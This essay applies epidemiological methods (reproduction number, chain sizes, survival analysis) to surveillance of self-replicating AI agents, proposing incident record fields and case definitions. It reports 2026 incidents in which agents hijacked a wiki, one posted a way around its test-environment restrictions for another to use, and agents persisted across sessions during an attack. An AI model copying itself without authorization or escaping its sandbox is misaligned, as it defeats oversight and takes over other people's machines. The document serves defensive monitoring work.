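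After the report came out, other people found more sites. Axios reports in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and was sharing new sites within hours. Volunteers soon had a list of at least 14. Most of these finds are a handful of posts, many have not been independently confirmed, and most of the new sites have no known link to a particular company. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that some of the activity came before or after the period the first report covered. The true start may therefore be earlier than the table shows.

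Those later finds came quickly, which suggests that the hard part is knowing what to look for. But the search was also easier because the agents had posted in public under names like "OpenAIResearcher", and DseWiki keeps a history of all but its shortest edits. A replicator on somebody's server would leave no public record for volunteers to search.

The activity on the message boards is also the closest that any of these incidents came to spread. On DseWiki, one agent posted a way around the restrictions on its test environment, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it. Wu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an unsafe plan passes between agents through shared files. Nobody has shown that the second DseWiki agent passed the method on to a third, so this still isn't a chain in the sense needed here. The posts are public, so someone could try to trace who adopted what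 from whom.

Few of these discoveries were independent. Hugging Face's announcement preceded OpenAI's, which prompted Anthropic's review, and the attack also prompted the search that uncovered DseWiki. The incidents began at scattered times from January to July, but the disclosures came in a wave that began in mid-July. Someone who tracked only the disclosures could easily have thought that incidents had surged, when it was searching that had increased.

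The table also probably understates the typical delay, because it can include only incidents that somebody found. An incident that began in September 2026 and took as long to find as Anthropic's fourth would not be found until the spring of 2027.

### What a delay costs

Suppose that a replicator has an R of 1.2 and a generation time of two days. Its expected numbers grow by a factor of

R^(delay ÷ generation time)

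They double about every 7.6 days, and sixty unnoticed days are 30 generations, which multiply them by 1.2³⁰, or roughly 240. (This treats every generation as taking exactly two days. With the steady rates of copying and removal assumed earlier, the factor would be about 400.)

| Unnoticed for | R = 1.1 | R = 1.2 | R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days (OpenAI, Hugging Face) | 1.8 | 3 | 11 |
| 28 days (OpenAI, DseWiki) | 3.8 | 13 | 290 |
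| 60 days | 17 | 240 | 190,000 |
| 103 days (the public, DseWiki) | 140 | 12,000 | over a billion |

The largest figures are impossible in practice, because a replicator would run out of machines it could use long before reaching them. A delay does little harm below the threshold, because at R = 0.9 the expected number of copies falls by 96% over the same sixty days.

Outcomes also vary widely around the average of 240. At R = 1.2, about five in six single introductions die out by chance, and the rest would average about 1,400 copies after sixty days. A defender who checks only then will most likely find nothing, and otherwise will probably face a population too large to remove by hand.

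If defenders cut R to 0.8 on day 60, an outbreak of 240 copies would still take about 49 more days to shrink to one.

Anthropic expects slow replicators to appear first and to be a "bellwether" for faster ones, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. But even a population that doubles every three days would grow about a millionfold in sixty days if it had enough targets. A slow replicator would give useful warning only if people found it much sooner than they found most of the incidents in the table.

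All these calculations keep R constant while nobody notices, which assumes that the owners of infected machines keep removing copies for ordinary reasons, as the DseWiki moderator removed pages, without realizing what the copies are. If the owners don't remove them, R rises too. A copy that makes one successful copy every four days would have an R of 3 if it lasted the 12 days that OpenAI took to connect its agents with the Hugging Face breach, and an R of 7 if it lasted 28 days.

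## What should the record of one unauthorized copy contain?

Several of the dates behind these delays are accurate only to the month. To estimate R, investigators would need more precise dates for every copy. If a database records a chain of 40 copies as one incident, an analyst can learn almost nothing from it about how the copies spread.

### The minimum record

Ten fields would support most of the calculations.

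| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Start time, as a range if uncertain | Takedown time and generation time |
| Discovery time, with who discovered the copy and how | Delay in detection, and the detection fraction, q |
| Removal time, or "still running" | Takedown time |
| Who or what removed it | How R would change if that defence slowed down |
| Type of host | A separate R for servers, household devices and so on |
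| Model and version | Whether a change in R follows a model release |
| How the copy got its computing power | Who could have seen it, and where to look for others |
| Parent copy, if known | R, generation time and the size of each chain |
| Evidence of origin (a person, an escape or another copy) | The split between introductions and descendants |
| Number of copies it made, including zero | R and the dispersion, k |

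The record should include the copy's start time, even though it is hard to establish, because omitting it could lead to a serious underestimate of R. If a copy starts on 1 March, and the machine's owner notices it on 9 March and removes it on 10 March, its takedown time is nine days. If each copy makes one successful copy every four days, copies that last this long have an R of 9/4, or 2.25. An investigator who counted from the day the owner noticed would get a takedown time of one day and an R of 0.25.

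The record should state who discovered the copy as well as when. A moderator noticed the agents on DseWiki on 2 June, but Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports that the activity went undetected until late August. Both dates are reasonable because they refer to different discoverers.

The record should give the number of further copies a copy made, even if that number is zero. Copies that made none are easy to leave out, and omitting them inflates R. If seven of ten copies make none, two make one each and one makes four, R is 6/10, or 0.6. If people report only the three that spread, the estimate is 6/3, or 2. The field should be zero only if somebody checked, and blank otherwise.

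Recording how each copy was found helps to estimate q. If the logs of removed copies show that they started ten others, and the owners of the affected machines had independently reported six of those ten, q is about 60%. The true figure is probably lower, because copies related to a known one tend to run on machines that somebody monitors.

Much of this information has to come from logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers log timestamps, anonymized user and session identifiers, and the exact model version. It also recommends logging how an agent got access to each tool, for example with a user's credentials or by opening its own account. These recommendations are meant to help explain why an agent went wrong, so a record of spread also needs to include the copy's parent and offspring.

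Ezell and colleagues also note that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to notice two of its four breaches. It still had those transcripts, but if a copy ran on a customer's stolen key for that long, the logs of how it started might already be gone.

### A case definition

Investigators could grade unauthorized copies as suspected, probable or confirmed, the way epidemiologists grade cases of disease. Epidemiologists do this because conclusive evidence is often missing. Typically, a suspected case has symptoms of the disease, a confirmed case has a positive laboratory test, and a probable case falls in between.

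The definitions researchers use for testing are too narrow for surveillance. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts only a complete, functional replica on another machine. By that standard, Opus made no replicas in Palisade's tests, because it installed a Qwen model instead of its own weights. A self-spreading prompt would never count either. Surveillance should count every unauthorized copy as a case, including one that runs inside a hijacked agent.

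| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Suspected | Activity that looks like an agent's, such as an unexplained model on a GPU or a surge of calls on an API key, and nobody who accepts responsibility for it |
| Probable | The same, plus either recovered files (weights, harness or instructions) or logs of an agent at work |
| Confirmed | Both recovered files and logs showing that the copy worked, plus denials from the machine's owner and, for a closed model, the developer |
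| Rejected | An ordinary explanation, such as a forgotten research job |

This is a proposal, not an existing standard, and none of the incidents in the previous section seems to qualify as a case.

Many disease definitions count contact with a known case as evidence that someone has the disease. Doing the same for replicators would bias estimates of R upwards, because a copy that resembled a known one would qualify as a case more easily than a new introduction would. A copy's origin should therefore not affect its grade.

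Grading each record by the strength of its evidence lets an analyst repeat a calculation without the weaker cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues failures of AI agents and requires a source and a supporting quotation for each record. It rates 457 of its 487 records as high-confidence and 30 as medium, and leaves out 52 leads that lacked support. In its main group of records, 24% of events caused real harm. With only high-confidence records, the figure is 22%, so the result doesn't depend much on the weaker ones.

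### What counts as one copy

Several processes on one machine count as one copy if they act together, as a controller and its subagents do, but as separate copies if each has its own memory and could carry on without the others. A replicator that keeps its place from one session to the next also counts as one copy throughout. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent saved its place across short-lived sessions using public text-sharing and file-drop sites, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank.

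A model can also run across several devices, as one did on 15 TV boxes in Anthropic's experiments. The record would show one copy with 15 hosts, and its removal time would be when too few boxes remained to run the model. Counting each box as a separate copy would record a single introduction as a chain of 15 and give an R of 14/15, or 0.93, for a system that had never copied itself.

A copy that goes dormant and later resumes with the same memory is still the same copy, and its record should show the gap. If defenders wipe a copy and a scheduled job later reinstalls it from a stored file, the reinstalled copy is a new one, and its parent is the copy that left the file. The removal time should therefore stay provisional until somebody has checked for stored files and scheduled jobs.

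A copy that a person starts counts as an introduction, even if the person took the files from an earlier unauthorized copy. Counting it as the earlier copy's offspring would inflate R.

Copies that a person told an agent to make are harder to classify. If copying would stop without new instructions, each copy should count as an introduction. If one initial instruction keeps the copying going through later generations, the later copies are descendants, because the spread no longer needs a person. The agent's prompts would usually show which case applies, but disclosures don't always include them. In August, IST was still asking what the prompts in that summer's incidents contained.

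A copy that pays for a cloud server with cryptocurrency should count as unauthorized if no person or organization accepts responsibility for the account, even though the cloud company has consented in a narrow sense.

### Tracing descent

The best evidence of parentage is a pair of matching logs, one from the parent's machine recording the launch command and one from the child's machine recording the files arriving and the agent starting. Investigators will often have only one, because the machines belong to different people. A replicator with administrator access could also delete or alter the logs.

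File hashes are easier to collect. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and identical files give identical hashes. Everybody who downloads the same release of an open model gets the same weights, so a match on the weights identifies the model but doesn't show which copy was the parent. A match on an unusual harness is better evidence of parentage. A mismatch proves little, because changing one character in a file gives a completely different hash.

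Two copies that use the same stolen key or cryptocurrency wallet probably have a common source. But this doesn't show which copy came first, and criminals may sell one key to several buyers.

Inherited instructions and memory files can sometimes show the order in which copies were made. If copy B's memory contains copy A's notes plus some of its own, and copy C's contains all of B's, the likely order is A, B, C. This method fails if agents summarize or rewrite their notes. Shared text may also show only that copies are related. Axios reports that the search for more sites like DseWiki relied on the agents' odd names and reused phrases, which mostly didn't reveal who was running the agents.

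In a simulation, every infection can be traced. In one run in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 20 of the 23 infected assistants belonged to the lineage of a single starting assistant. Without records of parentage, an investigator would know only that three poisoned files had led to 23 infections.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register in which each authorized copy has its own entry, filed under the agent that created it. Any service that checked the register could then spot an unregistered copy. The register wouldn't help trace an open model running on stolen machines, since nobody would have registered it.

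Some copies' parents will remain unknown, and an analyst shouldn't assume that those copies are introductions. Suppose that of 20 copies, 8 are introductions, 7 are descendants and 5 have no known origin. R would be 7/20, or 0.35, if all five were introductions, and 12/20, or 0.6, if all five were descendants. Like the measles estimate, this calculation is reliable only where most chains have died out. Kumar and colleagues handle disputed labels in the same way. They estimate that 33% of events in which the agent itself acted involved real harm, with a range of 27% to 42% when every disputed label is resolved one way or the other.

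### Failed attempts and search effort

The record should include failed attempts to replicate and how far each one got. A copy that attacks fifty machines and fails every time has no more offspring than one that never tries, but it is much more worrying. In Palisade's tests, a record of only the working copies would have missed how close Opus 4 came to succeeding in the runs that failed.

Recording failed attempts may also reveal a change in R before there are any long chains to measure. If 2 of 400 recorded attempts succeed in one quarter and 8 of 400 in the next, the success rate has risen from 0.5% to 2%. For copies that each try 40 machines, R would rise from 0.2 to 0.8. With counts this small, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine even if the true rate had not changed. Other industries have collected such reports, and *Designing Incident Reporting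 Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses near-miss reporting.

Every search also needs a record, even if it finds nothing. The record should list which machines or logs people searched, how many, for which dates, and by what method. If a team finds 5 copies on 1,000 servers in one quarter and 20 on 4,000 in the next, the count has quadrupled, but the share of servers with a copy is still 0.5%. Without the number of servers searched, the extra searching would look like spread.

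The record should include how the searched items were chosen as well as how many there were. Anthropic's first review found about 2,500 times as many incidents per item searched as its wider one, even though the incidents were almost the same, because the first review had concentrated on the runs most likely to contain them. The record should also include the dates covered. METR's (2026) investigation of the Hugging Face attack focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, so its findings can't rule out similar behaviour in other weeks.

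Press coverage can track events poorly, as it does for self-driving cars. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that draws mainly on the news. The monthly counts were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match). Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not produce a statistically significant correlation.

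California also collects the miles driven, so researchers can calculate collisions per mile. Deepfakes have no equivalent figure, so Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub as a rough substitute. After they adjusted for that and for media attention, the rise appeared in March 2022, about a year before the surge in raw counts. For replicators, analysts would need both the number of machines that could host a copy and the number that somebody checked, because either can change without the other.

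### What the public databases hold

The DseWiki incident is a good test of the existing databases because the wiki's edit history shows when it happened. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that groups news articles into incidents. The monitor has at least three entries for this event. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates the start of the activity to May 2023, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates it to spring 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the event with the attack on Hugging Face and gives no start date.

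Both of the OECD's dates are wrong. The agents' first edits to DseWiki date from 24 May 2026, and Stanciuc also places the activity in May and June of that year. The OECD labels the monitor's summaries as AI-generated, which may explain the errors. With these dates, an incident that lasted about a month would appear to have lasted three years, which would ruin any estimate of takedown time.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* has the correct date, combines three reports into one entry, and names a human editor. But it lists DseWiki, the victim, among the AI systems implicated.

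| Information | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | May 2023, spring 2024 or none | 24 May 2026 |
| End or removal date | None | None |
| Model and version | "OpenAI agents", no version | "AI agent systems", no version |
| Parent or number of copies | None | None |
| Failed attempts or search effort | None | None |
| Who suffered harm | General public (two entries), business (one) | Website operators, the wiki and "information integrity" |

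Duplicate records could also distort R. If an analyst mistook three records of a lone copy for three members of one chain, they would calculate R as 2/3 instead of zero. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 of their 602 candidate records as duplicates, nearly one in five.

Merging can also go too far. The AI Incident Database groups an incident with an earlier one if both have the same causes, harms and AI system. The copies in a chain would usually share all three, so a growing outbreak could remain a single entry. Kumar and colleagues likewise give a whole campaign one record. These rules make sense for a catalogue of the ways AI can fail, and Kumar and colleagues say their catalogue can't be used to estimate failure rates.

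More detailed forms wouldn't necessarily prevent a chain of copies from being recorded as one entry. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) adds fields such as cause and severity, and OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria, but both are designed to describe incidents. A database of replicators would need a record for each copy, linked to a record for the chain.

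### A fictional example

The copy, the organisations and the events in this record are invented.

| Field | Entry (fictional) |
|---|---|
| Record and grade | Copy 17; suspected on 8 March 2027, confirmed on 11 March |
| Start | 3 March, between 02:00 and 14:00 |
| Discovery | 8 March, 09:00, by a university's IT staff, after an alert about GPU use |
| Removal | 9 March, 11:00, by the same staff; no stored files or scheduled jobs left |
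| Host | University server with one data-centre GPU |
| Model and version | Open model with 27 billion parameters, unmodified; hash on file |
| Computing power | A researcher's stolen password |
| Parent | Copy 11 (probable) |
| Evidence of origin | Another copy: the memory file contains Copy 11's notes up to 3 March, 01:50; no sign of a human operator |
| Attempts | 63 machines attacked, 9 entered, files moved to 2, working copy on 1 |
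| Copies made | 1 (Copy 21, started on 6 March at 20:00) |
| Search effort | Staff checked all 140 of the university's GPU servers for 1 February to 9 March and found no other copy |
| Unknown | Whether the copy altered its logs before 4 March |

Copy 17 was taken down 5.9 to 6.4 days after it started, and 26 hours after it was discovered. One of its 63 attempts to replicate succeeded, starting an offspring 3.3 to 3.8 days into Copy 17's run.

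## How can chain sizes and takedown times show the distance from the threshold?

An analyst can estimate R from records like the one for Copy 17 by comparing the number of introductions with the total number of copies, fitting a model to the sizes of all the chains, or multiplying the copying rate by the average takedown time. If the estimates disagree by more than chance would explain, the records are probably missing some copies or parents.

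### The share of introductions

The measles estimates for Iran relied on the share of introductions, and the formula follows from the mean chain size. Suppose that n introductions have led to N copies in total, counting the introductions themselves, and that every chain has died out. The mean chain size in the records is N/n. Below the threshold, the expected mean is 1/(1 − R), so

N/n = 1/(1 − R), which gives R = 1 − n/N

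With 20 introductions among 50 copies, the mean chain has 2.5 copies and R is 1 − 20/50, or 0.6.

The formula works no matter how much replicators differ in the number of copies they make. *Estimating Transmission Potential of H5N1 Viruses Among Humans in Egypt* derives it for bird flu from a simple model in which each patient infects either one other person or nobody. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith show that it also gives the best estimate when some patients infect many people, whatever the value of k.

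They applied it to 209 cases of monkeypox recorded between 1980 and 1984 in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. Field teams judged that 147 of them had caught the virus from animals, so R was 1 − 147/209, or 0.30. But the 209 cases formed only 125 clusters, because 19 clusters contained more than one person infected by an animal. An analyst who treated each cluster as a single chain would get 1 − 125/209, or 0.40.

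Unfinished chains are another source of error. A copy that is still running may make more copies, so counting its chain as it stands gives too low an R. Leaving the chain out also makes R too low, because long chains take longer to finish and are therefore more likely to be excluded. If the two largest of the 20 chains above are still active and have 15 copies between them, dropping them leaves 18 introductions among 35 copies and lowers the estimate from 0.6 to 0.49. *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore, March 2020* keeps unfinished clusters in the data and adjusts the probability of each cluster size to allow for the cut-off date.

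It can also be hard to tell when a chain has finished. Fozard, Thomson and Illingworth (2024), in *Epidemiological inference at the threshold of data availability*, studied a case of swine-origin influenza found in the UK in November 2023. They calculated that officials could have declared the outbreak over, with 95% certainty, between 19 and 29 days after detecting it, depending on how likely the health system was to notice a case. For replicators, the wait would also have to allow for dormant copies and stored files.

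### What the sizes of the chains add

Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith's full method uses the number of chains of each size, not just the mean. They assume that the number of people each patient infects follows a negative binomial distribution, which has R as its mean and k as its measure of unevenness. The probability that a chain ends with exactly s members is then

P(s) = Γ(ks + s − 1) ÷ [Γ(ks) × Γ(s + 1)] × (R/k)^(s − 1) ÷ (1 + R/k)^(ks + s − 1)

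where Γ, the gamma function, extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For a chain with a single member, this simplifies to (1 + R/k)^(−k). The analyst picks values for R and k, calculates the probability of each recorded chain, and multiplies the probabilities together. A computer then searches for the pair of values that gives the highest product.

The two invented records below have the same number of introductions and copies, so the estimate of R is 0.6 for both.

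| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Single copies | 9 | 17 |
| Chains of 2 to 4 copies | 9 (four of 2, three of 3, two of 4) | 2 (both of 3) |
| Larger chains | One of 6, one of 10 | One of 27 |
| Introductions and total copies | 20 and 50 | 20 and 50 |
| Estimate of R | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Better explanation, at R = 0.6 | Even copying, by a factor of about 180 | k = 0.2, by a factor of about 130 |

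"Even copying" means a very large k. The factors compare the probability of the whole record under even copying with its probability at k = 0.2.

The chain of 27 in Record B could have come mostly from one copy that landed on a machine holding the passwords to two dozen others, with hardly any of its offspring managing to copy themselves. If R were 0.9 and copying were even, only about 8 of the 20 introductions would have made no copies, compared with 17 in the record. But with uneven copying (k = 0.2), the same R would leave about 14 introductions without copies, which isn't very different from 17, so Record B doesn't rule out a high R. Uneven copying also makes the margin of error for R about twice as wide here as even copying would.

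For monkeypox, Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith estimated k at 0.36 from chain sizes and 0.33 from records of who infected whom. Both kinds of data gave the same estimate of R with the same margin of error, but the records of who infected whom gave a narrower range for k. Investigators with limited time will therefore improve their estimate of R more by getting the size of every chain right than by reconstructing a few chains in detail.

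The value of k also determines how large a chain should cause alarm. With the monkeypox values, there is a 95% chance that the largest of 100 chains has fewer than 17 cases. If investigators wrongly assumed that spread was even, they would set that limit at 10. If they instead wanted a limit that only one chain in a thousand should exceed, the same assumption would lead to about five times as many investigations. Overestimating k in this way also makes tests more likely to detect a change in R that hasn't happened. In Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith's simulations of 100 chains with constant R, this happened 5% of the time when they estimated k from the data, but 11% or 16% of the time when they fixed k at values that were too high.

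A single large cluster can make spread look closer to the threshold than it is, as more recent mpox data show. Paredes, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Viral introductions and return to baseline sexual behaviors maintain low-level mpox incidence*, examined 64 clusters from Los Angeles County in 2023 and 2024, the largest of which had 16 sequenced cases. They calculated that with a k of about 0.36, a cluster of that size was highly probable even if R was as low as 0.45. Replicators could well spread this unevenly, as the poisoned files did among assistants running Kimi-K2.6.

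A chain may also be small because it ran out of targets. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith's model predicted more long chains of monkeypox than the field teams found, possibly because the virus had already infected the susceptible people in a household. A replicator confined to one company's network could stop for the same reason, and its estimated R would then be lower than its R on a larger network.

### Copying rate times lifetime

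An analyst can also estimate R by multiplying the copying rate by the average time to takedown. This estimate can exceed 1, and it doesn't require finished chains. But the analyst has to account correctly for copies that are still running, because their takedown times are unknown.

Suppose that two introductions have led to ten further copies. Defenders have removed eight of the twelve, which ran for a total of 24 days. The other four are still running and have accumulated 16 days so far. Averaging only the removed copies gives a takedown time of 24/8, or 3 days. That is too short, because it leaves out the copies that have avoided removal. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, counts the time that every copy has run. If the chance of removal is the same each day, the average takedown time is the total running time divided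 by the number of removals:

(24 + 16) ÷ 8 = 5 days

The twelve copies made ten copies in 40 days of running time, or one every four days. R is therefore 5/4, or 1.25. Using the 3-day average would give 0.75 and wrongly put R below the threshold. The formula for introductions would give 1 − 2/12, or 0.83, because it treats the four running copies as finished. With so few copies, none of these figures is precise.

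The chance of removal may change as a copy ages. For example, an owner might notice a copy when the monthly electricity bill arrives. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard technique in medical statistics, allows for this by updating the estimated share of copies surviving at each removal. If investigators know of four copies still running at the age of two days, and defenders remove one of them at that age, the estimated share falls by a quarter. A copy last seen running at three days counts among those at risk only until that age.

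The copying rate may also change with age, so a fuller calculation multiplies the share of copies still running at each age by the copying rate at that age, then adds up the results. The figures in this example are invented.

| Age of copy | Average share still running | Successful copies per day | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Days 2–3 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
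| Days 4–7 | 40% | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Days 8–14 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Total | | | 0.82 |

If defenders could remove every remaining copy at the end of the third day, R would fall from 0.82 to 0.51, but if they did so after a week, it would fall only to 0.75. The calculation also shows how much faster defenders would need to be to lower R by a given amount.

Older copies may remain dangerous, because a replicator that kept retrying difficult targets, like the worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, would keep making copies for as long as it ran, unless it exhausted the targets within reach.

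The weakness of this estimate is that it requires a count of every copy that each replicator made, including any that nobody has found. The parent's own logs are the best source for this count. The takedown times also need to come from a fair sample of copies, and hidden, long-lived copies are the most likely to be missing.

### What happens when parents are missing

Records of replicators would almost certainly be incomplete, which can make the estimate based on introductions badly wrong. Suppose R is 0.9 and there are 1,000 copies, of which 100 are introductions and 900 are descendants. If investigators find each copy independently with probability q = 0.3, they find 30 introductions and 270 descendants on average.

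They have also found the parents of only 81 of those 270 descendants, or 30%. If they count every copy without a known parent as an introduction, they will report 219 introductions among 300 copies. Their estimate will then be 1 − 219/300, or 0.27, when the true value is 0.9.

Below the threshold, a fraction R of the copies investigators find are descendants, and investigators have found the parents of a fraction q of those, so their estimate of R is about qR. When spread becomes self-sustaining, almost all copies are soon descendants rather than new introductions, so the estimate settles near q.

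| True R | Estimate if q = 0.3 | Estimate if q = 0.6 | Estimate if q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Well above 1, after long growth | about 0.30 | about 0.60 | about 0.90 |

With q at 0.3, an outbreak could cross the threshold and keep growing while the estimate rose only from 0.27 to 0.30. Better searching would raise the estimate even if R stayed the same. When R is below the threshold, dividing the estimate by q would correct it, but q is hard to measure. An analyst who believed q was 0.4 would correct 0.27 to 0.68 instead of 0.9.

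A different way of searching can produce the opposite error. *Using Routine Surveillance Data to Estimate the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Zoonoses* (Cauchemez, Epperson and colleagues, 2013) considers a disease with an R of 0.7 and a health system that detects 1% of cases. Whenever a case is detected, investigators find everyone else in its chain. Large chains are much more likely to contain a detected case, so the chains they find average 18.3 cases, while the true mean is 3.3. The formula for introductions would then give an R of about 0.95.

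Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith simulated both kinds of searching and concluded that estimates from chain sizes are fairly reliable if investigators find at least 80% of cases. The incidents of 2026 give little reason to expect investigators to find that large a share of replicators.

### The remedy from influenza

Cauchemez and colleagues estimate R without complete chains by checking whether each detected patient caught the virus from an animal or from another person. If both kinds of infection are equally likely to be detected, the share of detected cases that came from animals, G, equals the share among all cases. Below the threshold, that share is 1 − R, so R = 1 − G. The result doesn't depend on q or k.

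In the example above, the investigators found 300 copies, 30 of which were introductions. If they could establish the origin of all 300, they would calculate 1 − 30/300 = 0.9, which is correct even though they missed 70% of the copies and most of the parents.

Cauchemez and colleagues developed the approach for a new influenza variant that people in the United States were catching from pigs. Doctors found 12 human cases in six clusters between August and December 2011, mostly in children under 10. The researchers assumed that a patient had caught the virus from pigs if symptoms began within four days of contact with them, then looked more closely at possible cases of human transmission.

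Officials had searched for further cases after finding the first in a cluster, so the 12 cases weren't detected independently. The researchers therefore used only the first detected case in each cluster and calculated F, the share of these that came from pigs. When officials detect only a small share of cases, R is approximately 1 − F. Three of the six first cases came from pigs, giving an R of about 0.5. The lower end of the 95% interval was 0.2, and the upper end ranged from 0.8 to above 1, depending on the assumed detection rate and k. For other swine variants, 17 of 21 first cases came from pigs, giving an R of about 0.2, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.15).

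The estimate from first cases becomes less accurate as detection improves. If officials caught every case immediately, the first detected case in each chain would always be the introduction, and 1 − F would be zero whatever the true R was. The US health system was probably detecting about 0.5% of infections, which is low enough to avoid this problem. If it had been detecting 10%, the estimate would have been 0.6 to 0.7. So when q is unknown, 1 − F is a lower limit for R.

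In 2012, reported cases rose to 309. According to *Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk*, most of those patients had direct or indirect contact with pigs, and there was no evidence that the virus was spreading in the community. The rise in cases did not mean that R was close to 1. Cauchemez and colleagues did not apply their method to the 2012 data because officials had asked doctors to test sick people who had recently been near pigs, which would have inflated the share of cases caught from animals and made R look too low. Replicator surveillance would have the same problem if it concentrated on AI companies' test environments, where it would find mostly introductions.

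The method has agreed with more detailed work elsewhere. In Bangladesh, 60 of 122 recorded cases of Nipah virus between 2001 and 2007 came from animals, which gives an R of 0.51. Researchers who traced patients' contacts estimated 0.48. But there too, investigators had searched for cases around known ones, so Cauchemez and colleagues warn that both figures may be too high.

### How to tell where an AI copy came from

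In the influenza study, a patient who had not recently been near a pig had probably caught the virus from a person. The equivalent evidence for an AI copy would show that it was started by another unauthorized copy rather than by a person or an escape from a test. Investigators wouldn't need to find or identify the parent copy. They could also check only the first copy found in each cluster, as the influenza researchers did with patients.

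Investigators can trace the causes of events on the infected machine. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) describes provenance analysis, in which investigators map how programs, files, network connections and users affected one another, then work backwards from what they detected. For a replicator, they might trace the running model to the program that launched it, then to the login used to install the files.

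The trail often becomes unclear at that login, because a person or an agent could use a stolen password. Logs from the machine at the other end of the connection may show which it was. If they show an agent issuing the commands, the new copy is a descendant.

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied what such logs might contain. They installed the agent framework OpenClaw on a virtual machine, performed a series of actions, and compared disk images to see which files had changed. OpenClaw's "spawnedBy" field can record which session started a subagent. This is useful because the subagent's own transcript labels its first instruction as coming from a user, even when another agent wrote it. An investigator with only that transcript could easily mistake a descendant for an introduction.

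Some of this evidence disappears quickly. OpenClaw deletes general logs more than 24 hours old, no later than the next time it starts. By default, it keeps each entry in its list of subagents for about 60 minutes. Transcripts often last longer because OpenClaw renames deleted ones instead of erasing them. However, the study covers only subagents within one installation, and replicators aren't designed to keep equally useful records of the copies they make on other people's machines.

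The replicator's instructions may not help either. In the three-hop chain run by Air and colleagues, each copy passed on the original prompt unchanged, so finding that prompt on the last machine wouldn't show whether a person or another agent had started the copy there. A direct transfer of the weights from another infected machine would be better evidence, but there would be no such transfer if the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face. The folders, startup scripts and ways of transferring files also varied, so investigators can't rely on a single pattern.

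If a copy consists of text files and calls a commercial model, the company that runs the model might have the best evidence. Its logs could contain both the parent's launch command and the new copy's first request, but someone would have to check them before the company deleted them. For a self-spreading prompt, investigators would check whether the file or message that delivered it came from an attacker or from an infected agent.

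Epidemiologists can often use genetics to separate new introductions from local spread. Paredes and colleagues did this with 497 viral genomes from Los Angeles and found that introductions made up roughly 20–30% of new cases. By the formula R = 1 − G, that corresponds to an R of about 0.7 to 0.8, which fits their conclusion that R was below 1. *Estimating the reproduction number and transmission heterogeneity* (Tran-Kiem and Bedford, 2024) estimates R and k from the sizes of groups of patients whose viruses have identical genomes. This works because viruses mutate as they spread, so a long chain gradually splits into several such groups.

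Exact copies of a model's weights don't mutate, so every copy of the same release would fall into one enormous group. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested small language models that copy and mutate their own weights, which would leave a record of descent. But selection lowered the mutation rate, and a language model can reduce its own rate to zero. Memory files are probably a better substitute for a genome because they change as a copy works.

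Digital signatures could help rule out legitimate agents. *AI Identity* (2026) discusses signed records of how a model was trained, modified and deployed. An unauthorized copy of an open model would probably have no valid deployment record, but a missing record wouldn't show whether a person or another copy had started it.

Investigators would therefore need a working rule, like the four-day rule for contact with pigs. They could, for example, classify a copy as a descendant if an AI agent was running on the machine that installed it. The rule would sometimes be wrong, because criminals also work through machines they have already broken into. Near the threshold, mistaking descendants for introductions affects the estimate much more than the reverse. In the example with 30 introductions and 270 descendants, misclassifying 10% of the descendants as introductions lowers the estimate from 0.9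 to 0.81. Misclassifying 10% of the introductions as descendants raises it only to 0.91.

Some copies will have no usable evidence of their origin. If the evidence is missing for reasons unrelated to origin, an analyst can leave those copies out. Otherwise the analyst can only give a range for R, as in the earlier example with five copies of unknown origin, and the range may be too wide for defenders to judge whether the threshold is close.

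### When R changes suddenly or passes 1

An estimate based on where each copy came from still can't exceed 1, the same limitation as with the Toronto worm. Cauchemez and colleagues give the example of cholera in the Dominican Republic in 2010, where officials linked only 3 of the first 59 confirmed cases to the epidemic in neighbouring Haiti. The formula gives an R of 0.95, but the true R could have been well above 1. If the share of introductions among replicators fell that low, an analyst would need copying rates and takedown times to tell whether R was above or below 1.

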